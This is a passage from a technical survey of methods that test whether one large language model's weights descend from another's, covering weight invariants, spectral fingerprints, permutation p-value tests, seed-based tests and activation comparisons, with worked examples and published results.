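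HuRef uses three, each of them a product in which the possible rearrangements cancel. Let E hold the embeddings of a chosen set of tokens, one per row. The query–key invariant is then

E QᵀK Eᵀ

The product QᵀK cancels any rotation inside the attention head, as derived above. The two copies of E cancel any reordering of the embedding dimensions, since E, Q and K are all reordered in the same way. The rows and columns of the result correspond to tokens, which both models share, so the two models' results need no further alignment. The other two invariants replace QᵀK with the value–output product and the product of the feed-forward matrices, respectively.

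HuRef's score is the cosine between the invariants of two models. Developers who won't release their weights can convert the invariants into a picture of a dog and publish that, with a cryptographic proof that the picture was honestly computed. Models with a common base should produce similar dogs. According to Zeng and colleagues, 72 people answered 51 questions each about such pictures and were right 94.74% of the time. But the image generator sometimes draws similar dogs for unrelated models, so an examiner who has the weights should compare the invariants directly.

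### AWM: align first, then compare

AWM (Zeng et al., ICLR 2026) uses only the embedding, query and key matrices. It first matches the embedding dimensions of one model to those of the other.

AWM keeps the embedding rows of the tokens that both vocabularies contain. Each dimension is a column of numbers, one per shared token. If one model descends from the other, each of the ancestor's columns should reappear somewhere in the descendant, slightly altered and perhaps with its sign reversed. AWM computes the cosine between every column of one model and every column of the other, and looks for the one-to-one pairing with the largest total absolute cosine.

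Matching the columns is an assignment problem: each column must be paired with a different one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Taking the best match first can give a lower total. Suppose column A has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with columns 1 and 2, and column B has cosines of 0.85 and 0.1 with them. Pairing A with 1 leaves B with 2, for a total of 1.0, while the opposite pairing gives 1.65. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method from the 1950s, finds the best total without trying every pairing. The sign of each matched cosine then shows whether that dimension was flipped.

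AWM applies the same reordering and sign flips to the first model's query and key matrices. The results may still differ from the other model's matrices by a rotation that RoPE permits, so AWM compares them using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure that ignores rotations. Estimating the rotation instead would introduce millions of adjustable numbers for a large matrix.

Let X be the first model's aligned query matrix, turned so that it has one row per embedding dimension, and let Y be the second model's. The product XXᵀ is a table of dot products between the rows of X. Rotating X to XR doesn't change the table, because XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. CKA compares the two tables:

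CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(XXᵀ, YYᵀ) / √(HSIC(XXᵀ, XXᵀ) · HSIC(YYᵀ, YYᵀ))

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) centres both tables so that their rows and columns sum to zero, then multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. It also includes a constant factor, which cancels in CKA. CKA is therefore the cosine between the two centred tables. It is unaffected by rotations but changes if the rows are reordered, so the alignment has to come first.

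In this plain form, CKA has a high baseline. The diagonal of each table contains squared lengths, which are always positive, so the tables of unrelated matrices resemble each other. For two matrices of independent random numbers with m rows and n columns, the expected value is about n/(m + n), or one half for square matrices. AWM avoids this with an unbiased version of HSIC. It sets the diagonals to zero, calls the resulting tables S and T, and computes

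HSICᵤ(S, T) = [tr(ST) + (1ᵀS1)(1ᵀT1)/((m−1)(m−2)) − 2(1ᵀST1)/(m−2)] / (m(m−3))

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and 1 stands for a column of m ones. The correction makes a large difference. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, ordinary fine-tunes scored 356 standard deviations away from independent models with the unbiased version and only 18 with the plain one.

The final score is the average size of the corrected CKA over the query and key matrices of all layers. If the models have different numbers of layers, AWM solves a second assignment problem to pair the layers. The comparison takes less than 30 seconds on one NVIDIA 3090 graphics card, and about 100 shared tokens are enough for the alignment.

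### How AWM and HuRef performed

Zeng and colleagues tested AWM on 60 derived pairs and 90 independent ones. There are ten derived pairs for each of six kinds of later change: supervised fine-tuning, continued pretraining, reinforcement learning, extension to images or sound, pruning, and upcycling. The independent pairs are all the possible pairs within a group of ten models with about 7 billion weights and within another group of ten with about 13 billion.

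AWM separated the two sets without error, though 90 pairs from 20 models are too few to establish a very low error rate. Under AWM, the independent pairs had a mean similarity of 0.49% in the smaller group and 0.26% in the larger, and none scored above 1.5%. HuRef's means were 3.56% and 2.17%, with a maximum of 12.0% for the pair Llama-2-7B and MPT-7B. REEF, a method based on activations, averaged above 40% on the same pairs.

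For the derived pairs, the paper gives z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a pair's similarity is from the mean for independent pairs. These can look more impressive than the underlying similarities. The published figures imply that one standard deviation is only about 0.28 percentage points for AWM and 2.2 for HuRef. The table uses the AWM figure to convert AWM's z-scores back into approximate similarities.

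| Derived model | Later change | AWM similarity | AWM z-score | HuRef z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 100% | 355 | 44.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 99.95% | 355 | 44.2 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | Pruning and retraining | 84% | 298 | 7.6 |
| CodeLlama-7B | Continued pretraining, 520 billion tokens | 71% | 251 | 9.4 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | Upcycling | 49% | 173 | 4.0 |
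| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Continued pretraining, 5.5 trillion tokens | 38% | 135 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Pruning and retraining | 30% | 106 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Pruning and retraining | 3.8% | 12 | 0.3 |
| Highest independent pair | None | 1.5% | 4 | 4.2 |

Reinforcement learning barely changes the score. All ten pairs have z-scores between 355.23 and 355.27, which corresponds to a similarity of at least 99.99%. One pair is probably mislabelled, since the paper lists a 1.5-billion-weight model as a descendant of a 7-billion-weight one, with a nearly perfect score. If a developer declares a base and says it applied only reinforcement learning, a similarity of 90% would therefore be a warning sign, even though it would be overwhelming evidence that the two models are related.

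Continued pretraining lowers the score much more, but even after 5.5 trillion tokens, Qwen2.5-Coder scores far above every independent pair. HuRef fails on the same model, giving it a z-score of 0.57, which is typical of an independent pair. With a threshold high enough to exclude all 90 independent pairs, HuRef would miss five of the ten models with continued pretraining.

HuRef's long products probably explain much of this. Suppose training leaves each matrix with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to its original, and the changes are otherwise random. E QᵀK Eᵀ is a product of four matrices, so its similarity to the original product is about 0.5⁴, or 6%, which is within HuRef's range for independent models. AWM's table of dot products contains each matrix twice, so its similarity is about 0.5², or 25%, compared with at most 1.5% for independent models.

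AWM's weakest result is for Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta made by pruning an 8-billion-weight model to half as many layers and vectors half as long, then retraining what was left. The z-score of 12 is high, but the similarity is only about 3.8%, compared with 1.5% for the highest independent pair. The independent pairs also include no models of such different sizes, so they aren't ideal controls for this case. Chen and colleagues tested one pair of Pythia models of different sizes and obtained 0.45%, which suggests that the background is low there too.

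AWM can also fail when a developer replaces the parts it relies on. If a developer kept only the feed-forward matrices of an older model, AWM would not detect the descent, and if the developer replaced the embeddings entirely, the alignment step would fail. Upcycling normally leaves the embedding and attention matrices in place, so AWM suits a dispute like the one over Pangu.

### Fingerprints from singular values

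Spectral methods avoid alignment by comparing singular values. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the earlier derivation. If W′ = cPWQ, where c is a positive constant and P and Q are rotations or reorderings, then each singular value of W′ is c times the matching one of W. The ratios between singular values therefore stay the same, as does any statistic based only on them. The paper's statistic describes how quickly the largest singular values fall off, using a single number for each weight matrix.

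This lets an examiner compare models of any shape without matching their neurons. But singular values carry much less information than the matrix they come from. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has millions of entries but only 4,096 singular values, and two unrelated matrices can have similar singular values. Most methods then compress these values further.

GhostSpec, from *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), keeps comparatively many singular values. For each layer, it computes the singular values of the query–key and value–output products, keeps the largest and rescales them to run from 0 to 1. The distance between two layers is the mean squared difference between their rescaled values. To compare models of different depths, an alignment algorithm pairs layers in order and penalises gaps. An S-shaped curve then converts the average distance into a similarity between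 0 and 1.

On 55 pairs built around Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, GhostSpec reached an F1 score of 0.987. F1 combines the share of related pairs that a method finds with the share of its positive results that are correct, and 1 is perfect. The team chose the threshold that maximised F1 on these same pairs, so the score would probably be somewhat lower on new models.

Wang and colleagues also applied GhostSpec to the Pangu dispute. Pangu Pro MoE scored 0.93 against Qwen2.5-14B, higher than the 0.87 scored by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a known descendant of Qwen2.5-14B. This is better evidence for the accusation than the curve of standard deviations, because GhostSpec uses many more numbers per layer and the comparison includes a heavily retrained descendant.

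It is still inconclusive. In the same set of eight models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B scored 0.78, although Meta and Alibaba trained them independently. The S-shaped curve makes intermediate scores unstable. For example, Yi-1.5-9B scored 0.34 against Qwen2.5-14B but 0.55 against a fine-tune of that model. A shared training recipe is another possible explanation, since Chen and colleagues found closely matching singular values in Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, two sizes from one series. Wang and colleagues themselves call for further evidence. AWM would be more informative because it compares how the entries of each matrix are arranged, not just how strongly the matrix stretches space.

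*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) summarizes an entire model in eight numbers. The method takes the singular values of each layer's gate matrix and computes a single number for how evenly they are spread. It then divides the layers into eight groups by depth and averages these numbers within each group. The similarity of two models is the squared correlation between their lists of eight averages.

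This made no errors on a first set of 29 pairs, where the lowest score for an ordinary related pair was 0.973 and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.229. On a larger set of 120 pairs, a threshold of 0.9 found 90% of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 4 of the 90 unrelated ones (4.44%). Like the points on the curves of standard deviations, the eight numbers aren't independent. If they were independent random values, a squared correlation above 0.9 would occur only about 3 times in 10,000. A fingerprint this short is useful for searching a large collection for candidates, but it is too weak to support an accusation.

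### Fingerprints from singular directions

A matrix's singular vectors contain much of the information that its singular values leave out. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published a method that takes the 256 strongest singular vectors of each matrix and measures the angles between the spaces they span in two models. Their score averages the cosines of the three largest angles in each layer, then takes the three worst layers for each type of matrix. It is meant to detect small differences between models already known to share a base.

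In the study's main comparison, AWM and HuRef scored every such pair at least 0.997, but the direction scores varied widely. Llama-3.1-8B's direction score was 0.976 against a version fine-tuned on a tenth of the small instruction dataset Alpaca, 0.889 against one fine-tuned on all of it, and 0.814 against its official Instruct version. Qwen3-4B scored only 0.184 against its Thinking version.

Different training methods also left different patterns. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same data with three methods. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, mainly changed the directions of the query matrices. RAFT, which fine-tunes a model on its own highest-rated answers, changed the feed-forward matrices more. DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, changed little anywhere. These differences could eventually help an examiner check what kind of post-training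 a developer used, but the evidence comes from a single base model.

A low score on this measure is not evidence of independence, as the Qwen3-4B case shows. The score depends only on the worst-matching directions, which can change abruptly. If the 256th and 257th singular values are almost equal, a tiny update can swap their order and replace one direction with another at right angles to it. Unlike the singular values, the directions also change under the rotation in the derivation above, which left Σ unchanged but turned A into RA. An examiner would therefore have to undo any rearrangement before comparing directions.

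### Centred residual signatures

Thakur and Khoury return to products of matrices, but use shorter ones than HuRef. In an ungated feed-forward component, a matrix W₁ maps the running vector to the hidden units and W₂ maps them back. The product

M = W₂W₁

takes the running vector to a correction in the same coordinates. Reordering the hidden units turns W₁ into PW₁ and W₂ into W₂Pᵀ, and since PᵀP = I, M stays the same. Any rescaling of the units cancels too. Gated components have more than one path through them, so the method has to choose which matrices to multiply.

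Trained models share a feature in M that has nothing to do with descent. The entries on its diagonal tend to have the same sign, usually negative, so M contains a multiple of the identity matrix. Thakur and Khoury found this across six families of language models. As a test of lineage, the strength of this feature did worse than guessing. They therefore subtract it:

R = M − (tr(M)/d) I

Here d is the length of the running vector, so tr(M)/d is the average diagonal entry. R, which earlier stood for a rotation, now stands for what remains of M. This is the same remedy as subtracting the mean from normalisation scales. The method then computes the cosine between the R matrices of every pair of layers, matches the layers by solving an assignment problem, and averages the matched cosines.

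On small GPT-2-style models, the subtraction reduced the average similarity of independent pairs from 0.027 to 0.0015. Since 0.027 was already far below the score of an ordinary fine-tune, the reduction matters mainly for detecting descendants with very little similarity left. In the same experiments, fine-tuned models scored 0.98, and models with 70% of their weights pruned scored at least 0.855. Student models that started from new random weights and were trained by distillation scored about 0.002, like independent models.

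The test on public models used Llama-2-7B as the base. Its Chat version scored 0.995, Vicuna-7B scored 0.996, and CodeLlama-7B, which had long additional training on code, scored 0.336. Thakur and Khoury state that all seven independent models scored below 0.00005 in absolute value, but their table gives 0.0004 for OpenLLaMA-7B. Even if the higher figure is right, CodeLlama's score is more than 800 times as large.

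Thakur and Khoury's score changed by less than one part in ten million when they shuffled the hidden units, the same test that had destroyed the plain cosine. A rival method that realigns the hidden units of each layer worked equally well on the small models, but took 388 milliseconds per pair instead of 5. The main limitation of Thakur and Khoury's method is that both models must have the same number of layers and the same vector length. It therefore can't be used on Llama 3.2 1B or most other pruned models, whereas AWM at least returns a score for them.

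### Deliberate changes to the fingerprint

None of these invariants protects against someone who accepts some loss of quality to change the fingerprint itself. In Thakur and Khoury's experiment on small networks, performance fell by 1.5% when an attack lowered the score to the level of unrelated models, and by 12% when it pushed the score reliably below that level. He et al. lowered the similarity of a Qwen2.5-7B fine-tune to 0.891, just under their threshold of 0.9, while its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3.08%.

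## Tests that give a probability that two models are independent

AWM and the other fingerprints return a similarity score, and the examiner has to judge from control pairs how high a score indicates that two models are related. Zhu and colleagues instead calculate a p-value, the probability that two independent models would match at least as well as the suspect pair. A very small p-value is strong evidence that the models are related.

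A p-value is the probability of a match at least as strong as the one observed, assuming the models are independent. It is easily mistaken for the probability that they are independent, but to calculate that, an examiner would also need to know how plausible descent was before the test.

### Shuffled copies instead of retrained models

A test needs a null hypothesis, the claim that it tries to rule out. Zhu and colleagues write theirs as

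H₀: θ₁ ⊥ θ₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are all the weights of the two models and ⊥ means that they are statistically independent. They treat the starting weights as the only random ingredient. The data, its order and every other training choice belong to a fixed procedure A, which turns starting weights θ⁰ into final weights A(θ⁰). If the two sets of starting weights came from separate random draws, the final weights are independent too, however similar the two procedures were.

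To estimate how well independent models match by chance, Zhu and colleagues create comparison models by reordering a model's hidden units, because training many independent models would be too expensive.

Suppose a feed-forward component has three hidden units, which can be arranged in six orders. The program that set the starting weights drew each unit's weights in the same way, so all six orders were equally likely at the start. Training treats all units alike, so if units 1 and 2 had started in swapped positions, they would have ended in swapped positions and nothing else would have changed. All six orders of the finished model were therefore equally likely too, and an examiner can create the other five by reordering rows and columns of the weight matrices, without any training.

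The test compares all six versions with a second model. If the second model is independent, it has no connection with the order of the first model's units, so the real version has one chance in six of being the most similar. An ordinary descendant's unit 1 still resembles the first model's unit 1, so the real version will almost always be the most similar.

Each layer of Llama-2-7B has 11,008 hidden units, far too many to try every order, so the examiner draws T random shuffles and computes

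p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar as the real pair) / (T + 1)

The 1 in the numerator counts the real model. This is the standard formula for permutation tests. *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation* (2026) uses it and proves that it is valid at any sample size if shuffling leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. With 99 shuffles, the p-value is 0.05 if four copies are at least as similar as the real pair, and 0.01, the lowest possible value, if none are. A p-value of one in a million would take almost a million shuffles.

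The pseudocode in Zhu and colleagues' paper is easy to misread. It calculates one minus the share of copies that are less similar than the real pair. Following it literally would give 0 for a result that the paper reports as 0.01.

The shuffles can make a poor measure of similarity useful. Earlier researchers had rejected the plain distance between two models' weights as evidence because related models were sometimes further apart than unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues compared each distance with the distances for 99 shuffled copies of the same model, and this comparison separated all the related pairs from the rest. They suggest that the shuffles put the raw distances on a common scale.

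### When the guarantee holds

The argument assumes that neither the distribution of starting weights nor the training process depends on the order of the hidden units. Standard initialisation meets the first condition. The usual training algorithms, such as stochastic gradient descent and Adam, meet the second because they apply the same rule to every unit.

Training that set each unit's learning rate by its position would break the second assumption, though developers have little reason to do this. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, is a more realistic problem, because any fixed list of units to switch off treats some positions differently from others. Zhu and colleagues extend their proof to cover dropout by treating the list as random, and they note that language model developers now rarely use dropout. A developer could also break the symmetry after training,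 for example by sorting the hidden units according to how active they are.

Only one of the two models has to meet the assumptions. A developer who trained a model in the normal way can therefore test a stranger's model against it, and nothing the stranger did will raise the rate of false positives. However, a stranger who copied the model can easily evade detection by shuffling its hidden units, because the original order then matches no better than a random one.

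Distillation doesn't trigger the test for the same reason. Reordering a teacher's hidden units doesn't change its outputs, so a student trained only on those outputs can't learn the order of the units.

### Matching hidden units

Zhu and colleagues get p-values far below 0.01 without millions of shuffles by using a statistic whose distribution for independent models is known in advance. They take the up matrix, which has one row per hidden unit, from the same layer of both models and compute the cosine similarity between every row of one and every row of the other. They then pair the hidden units by solving the same kind of assignment problem as AWM.

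In an ordinary descendant, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. For independent models, every order of partners is equally likely. Spearman's rank correlation measures how close the partners are to the original order:

r = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of hidden units and dᵢ is the difference between unit i's position and its partner's. Take five units whose partners are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4. The differences are 0, 0, 0, −1 and 1, so their squares add up to 2 and

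r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9

Of the 120 possible orders, only the perfect one and the four that swap two neighbours give at least 0.9. The exact p-value is therefore 5/120, or 0.042.

With thousands of units, nobody can list all the orders. Zhu and colleagues convert r into

t = r√((h − 2)/(1 − r²))

and look up the probability in Student's t-distribution with h − 2 degrees of freedom. This is a poor approximation for five units, where it gives 0.019 instead of 0.042, but a good one for ordinary values of r when there are thousands. With 11,008 units, the r of independent models typically strays from zero by only about 0.01.

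Rank correlation is a slightly odd choice, because distant swaps lower r more than near ones. If units 1 and 5 had swapped places in the example, r would have been −0.6, although unit 5 is no more like unit 4 than it is like unit 1. The test is still valid, since any statistic has the same guarantee, but it may be less sensitive. A count of the units that pair with their own number would probably be better at detecting a small amount of copying, because a random order produces only one such unit on average.

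A second version of the test matches activations instead of weights. Zhu and colleagues run both models on the same sequences of random tokens, record the activations of each hidden unit, and pair the units whose activations are most alike.

### Combining the layers

Each layer gives its own p-value, and Fisher's method combines them. For L layers, it computes

X = −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L)

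If the null hypothesis is true, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom, and the combined p-value is the probability of a value at least as large as X.

Two layers with p = 0.01 give X = 18.4 and a combined p-value of about 0.001. Multiplying the p-values would give 0.0001, which exaggerates the evidence because many other pairs, such as 0.1 and 0.001, have a product that small. For two layers, the correct combined p-value is c(1 − ln c), where c is the product of the two p-values. Two p-values of 0.5 therefore combine to 0.60, which is still unremarkable.

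Fisher's method combines the layers' p-values into one and requires them to be independent. Zhu and colleagues prove that they are, because an examiner can shuffle the hidden units of one layer without changing any other layer. A single layer with a very small p-value is enough to make the combined p-value very small. A low combined p-value is therefore evidence against the claim that every layer is independent between the two models, but it doesn't show that a developer reused all of them.

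### Results on public models

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models that share the design of Llama-7B, which form 210 pairs. According to the public documentation, 69 pairs are related and 141 are independent. (The counts are slightly off, since the paper groups the models into six families, and 21 models in six families can't form exactly 69 related pairs.)

The table gives some p-values for comparisons with Llama-2-7B. "Floor" means 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less, about the smallest positive number that the standard 64-bit floating-point format holds at full precision.

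| Model | Relation to Llama-2-7B | Weight distance, 99 shuffles | Matched weights | Matched activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Independent | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Amber | Independent | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | Independent | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | Descendant | 0.01 | Floor | Floor |
| CodeLlama-7B | Descendant | 0.01 | Floor | Floor |
| Llemma-7B | Descendant | 0.01 | Floor | Floor |

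Both matching tests gave the lowest p-values they can report for all 69 related pairs, while the p-values of the independent pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the theory predicts. Llemma, a mathematics model, is the hardest case in the table. It descends from Llama 2 through Code Llama, and the two rounds of further training total about 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% of the number Meta used to train Llama 2. HuRef, by comparison, already had trouble with some models after long continued pretraining.

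The test also confirmed the origin of Miqu-70B, a model leaked from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive, Arthur Mensch, acknowledged the leak. Miqu's p-value against Llama-2-70B was at the floor. Llama-3.1-70B, which has the same architecture as Llama-2-70B, gave 0.57, so the match with Miqu doesn't come from the shared design. Ahmed, one of the paper's authors, has published code called *LLM Model Tracing*, which shuffles and realigns models' weights and measures the effect on their similarity.

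### A test that survives shuffling

The first test fails if someone shuffles the hidden units of a copied model, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second. Someone disguising a copy without changing its outputs has to move each hidden unit's rows in the gate and up matrices together. The second test therefore matches hidden units between the two models twice, once by their gate activations and once by their up activations, and computes the rank correlation between the two matchings instead of comparing one matching with the original order.

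Suppose someone copies a component with four hidden units and shuffles them, moving units 1, 2, 3 and 4 to positions 3, 1, 4 and 2. The squared differences between the old and new positions add up to 10, which makes r exactly 0, so the first test does not detect the copying. But matching the units by their gate activations and by their up activations gives the same order, 3, 1, 4, 2, so the correlation between the two matchings is 1.

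Because it uses activations, the second test also survives rotations of the running vector. Normalisation scales seem to prevent such rotations, but Zhu and colleagues show how to get around them. Let n be the vector after normalisation but before scaling, and let Γ be a diagonal matrix that holds the scales. The gate matrix then produces GΓn. Someone who wants to disguise the model can choose any rotation R and any new non-zero scales Γ′, and replace G with

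G′ = GΓRᵀ(Γ′)⁻¹

The rotated model has Rn where the original had n, so its gate activations are

G′Γ′Rn = GΓRᵀRn = GΓn

These are exactly the original activations. The same change works for the other matrices that read the vector, while those that write to it only need the rotation. Since Γ′ is arbitrary, finding unequal scales doesn't rule out this disguise.

Zhu and colleagues applied such a rotation to Llama-2-7B, which left its outputs unchanged, and compared the result with the original. The similarities on HuRef's three invariants were 0.08 to 0.10, within the range for independent models, some of which reached 0.13. The first test gave p-values of 0.52 for weights and 0.32 for activations, but the second still gave the smallest p-value it can report. AWM would probably fail, like HuRef and the first test, because it allows for reordering and sign flips of the rotated dimensions but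 not for general rotations.

### Why the second test has no proof

Shuffling a model's hidden units changes both matchings in the same way, so every shuffled copy gets the same score as the real model, and the real pair can't be ranked against the shuffled ones. The second test instead assumes that the gate and up matchings are unrelated when the models are independent.

This might not be quite true. Suppose in every language model, the units whose gates respond to program code also tend to have up activations that respond to code. Both matchings would then pair code units with code units, so they would have a small positive correlation even for independent models. With thousands of units, a small correlation is enough for a low p-value.

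In practice, the scores of the 141 independent pairs were close to evenly spread, as proper p-values would be. This supports treating the scores as p-values, but less strongly than 141 unrelated pairs would, because many of the pairs involve fine-tunes of the same few base models. The result also can't show how often the test gives extremely low values for independent models.

The twin OLMo models, which Zhu and colleagues trained on the same data from separate random starts, are a harder check. The second test gave p-values of 0.81 after 100 million tokens, 0.44 after 1 billion, 0.34 after 10 billion and 0.027 after 18 billion. Zhu and colleagues see no problem, and the lowest of four independent p-values would be 0.027 or less about 10% of the time by chance. Still, the values fall steadily, and 18 billion tokens is less than 1% of the training that Llama 2 received. A longer run would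 show whether the decline was due to chance.

### Other architectures and retrained layers

If two models have different numbers of hidden units, the second test pads the smaller set of activations with zeros. If a model has no gated component, Zhu and colleagues train one to imitate the existing ungated component and test that. They did this for the first layer of GPT-2 and got p-values between 10⁻⁷⁵ and 10⁻⁶⁰ for three of its descendants. Independent pairs gave p-values between 0.36 and 0.77.

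They used a similar procedure to simulate an attempt to remove the evidence. In Vicuna-7B, they replaced one feed-forward component at a time with a new one, twice as wide, that started from random weights. They trained each new component for 10,000 steps to reproduce the old one's outputs on random inputs, then compared it with the matching layer of Llama-2-7B. The p-value was 10⁻¹⁷⁴ or less for 31 of the 32 layers. It was about 10⁻²⁶ for layer 31, where the new component had also learned the old one's function much less accurately.

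This makes the test hard to evade, but it also shows that the test measures something slightly different from the null hypothesis. Each new component started from separately drawn random weights, so it counts as independent of the old one, but the test still detects a relationship because the new hidden units learned to resemble the old ones. Unlike the first test, the second can therefore be triggered by imitation. Ordinary distillation probably doesn't trigger it, since the student sees only the teacher's outputs, but training a student to reproduce the teacher's internal vectors layer by layer might.

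### Locating the reused parts

Since every layer has its own p-value, an examiner can also test which parts of a model came from another. Zhu and colleagues compared each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1-8B with each of the 28 layers of Llama 3.2-3B, and counted a pair as a match if the second test gave a value below 0.0001. That makes 896 comparisons, so if the values behave like real p-values, there should be about 0.09 false matches by chance.

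All 28 layers of the smaller model matched layers of the larger one, in the right order. The larger model's four unmatched layers were 11, 17, 23 and 29, so Meta apparently removed every sixth layer starting with layer 11. The matching also showed which hidden units Meta had kept in the first layer. The 8,192 units it kept were spread across the original 14,336 instead of being, for example, the first 8,192.

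Llama 3.2-1B has 16 layers, and the test matched 13 of them to layers of the 8B model. The first six match the first six of the 8B model, the next five match layers 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21, and the last two match layers 31 and 32. If the pattern of every third layer continued, the three unmatched layers would come from layers 24, 27 and 30. The test probably missed real matches there, so a layer without a match isn't necessarily new.

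The test did better on some other pruned models. All 32 layers of Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B matched their counterparts in Llama-2-7B with p-values below 10⁻⁹⁰. A 16-layer model that Nvidia made from Llama 3.1-8B turned out to contain the original's first 15 layers and its last layer.

Zhu and colleagues applied the first test to individual matrices of StripedHyena-Nous-7B, whose developers took some layers from Mistral-7B. In the first layer, the p-values were 10⁻¹⁸⁹ for the query matrix and 10⁻¹¹⁴ for the value matrix, but 0.52 for the gate matrix and 0.72 for the up matrix. The developers therefore seem to have reused the attention weights but not the MLP hidden units.

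These figures need some caution, because the proof covers hidden units, whose order is arbitrary. The rows of a query matrix are not interchangeable, since rotary position embedding rotates each pair of them at its own fixed speed. This hardly matters for the attention matrices, because their values are so small, but it might matter for a borderline result such as the 0.01 for the output matrix.

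### Reading a very small p-value

Even the smallest p-value a test can report doesn't measure how much of a model a developer reused. Suppose that 5% of the hidden units in one layer of a Llama-2-7B-sized model are copies, spread evenly through the layer, and the rest are new. The copied units pair with their originals and the others pair at random, so r is about 0.05. That is about five standard deviations above the value expected for independent models, which gives a p-value of about 8 in 100 million. Combining 32 such layers would make the p-value far smaller.

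The p-value also doesn't measure how close two models are. Vicuna, a light fine-tune, and Llemma, which was trained on 750 billion further tokens, both get the lowest p-value the test can report. A similarity score such as AWM's is more useful for telling them apart.

Like cosine similarity, the tests can't show which model came first. If two developers ran the same code with the same random seed (the number that determines the random draws), their models could start from identical weights. The tests would then correctly reject independence, even though neither developer had copied from the other.

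A low p-value is also not evidence of wrongdoing. Code Llama has the lowest p-value the test can report when compared with Llama 2 because Meta built it from Llama 2, which Meta disclosed. Whether reuse breaks a licence or contradicts a developer's public statements is a separate question.

### SeedPrints and other later tests

In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for traces of the random seed in a model's behaviour. Even an untrained model favours some tokens over others, and which ones it favours depends on the seed. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random text to untrained GPT-2-style models with 1.2 billion weights. With one seed, a single token made up 6.35% of the predictions for sequences of 1,024 tokens. With another seed, a different token made up 10.2%. Uniform predictions would have given each token about 0.002%.

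Li and colleagues trace this to the feed-forward and attention components, which push the vectors for different inputs towards a common direction that depends on the seed. The effect was much weaker in small Llama-style models, where the favourite token had less than 0.1% and changed with the length of the text.

SeedPrints therefore uses a subtler pattern. It feeds both models the same sequences of random vectors in place of token embeddings, and keeps the output positions that are among the lowest-scoring on average in both models. For each of these positions, it ranks the inputs by each model's scores and measures how well the two rankings agree. It then tests whether the agreement is higher than it would be between two tables of random numbers, and counts a p-value below 0.01 as evidence of shared lineage.

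In one experiment, the average correlation between an untrained model and its trained version was only about 0.006, but it was detectable over many inputs. Tong and colleagues trained four small models from different seeds on about 10 billion tokens. Each matched its own starting weights, with p-values between 0.007 and 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. When they compared models with the starting weights of a different seed, no p-value fell below 0.035, even though all four models had seen the same data in the same order.

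They then trained one of these models further on program code, a large change from its original web text. SeedPrints still identified it as a descendant. Four older methods, including HuRef and the standard deviations that Yoon and colleagues used against Pangu, scored it below the threshold of 0.8. These failures were partly due to the threshold. HuRef gave the true descendant 0.12 and an unrelated model 0.03, a difference that an examiner with suitable controls might well have noticed.

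On released models, SeedPrints has no clear advantage. When Tong and colleagues tested it on a benchmark of 58 models, a related pair scored higher than an unrelated one 99.2% of the time, compared with 99.4% for HuRef and 99.5% for the standard deviations. In the version published in 2026, they argue that such evaluations concentrate on fine-tuned models, where detection is easier, and can give a false sense of safety.

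The SeedPrints paper does not compare its method with the tests of Zhu and colleagues, which also check for shared starting weights. But both papers test Code Llama against Llama 2. SeedPrints gave a p-value of 0.002, while the matching tests of Zhu and colleagues gave the lowest p-value they can report, so SeedPrints seems to lose much more of its power over long training.

Its p-values also have a weaker basis, because they are correct only if the outputs of independent language models are as unrelated as tables of random numbers, which is plausible but unproven. Tong and colleagues warn that a p-value of 10⁻²⁶⁰ isn't meaningfully stronger evidence than one of 10⁻²⁰. Reordering the embedding dimensions should also defeat the method, because the same random vectors would no longer be equivalent inputs for the two models.

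Other tests don't need the suspect model's weights. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates permutation p-values from models' answers to prompts, with a guarantee that relies on a large-sample approximation. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) calculates exact p-values using the order of a model's training data.

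## Evidence from activations and outputs

Comparing weights requires both models' files, which many developers keep private. An examiner can still learn something from what the suspect model does when it runs.

### REEF, and why independent models look alike inside

Recording activations normally requires the weights too, so it doesn't help with a private model. Activation methods have the advantage of working even when the weights have been rearranged or the models have different shapes. REEF, which Jie Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, runs the same texts through both models and records the vector each model computes for each text. It then compares the two tables of vectors with centred kernel alignment (CKA), the measure AWM applies to weight matrices.

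AWM must match the embedding dimensions before using CKA. REEF can skip this step because each row is the same text in both tables. In effect, CKA checks whether the two models treat the same texts as similar. For example, the score rises if both models compute nearly the same vector for two recipes and a very different one for a legal contract.

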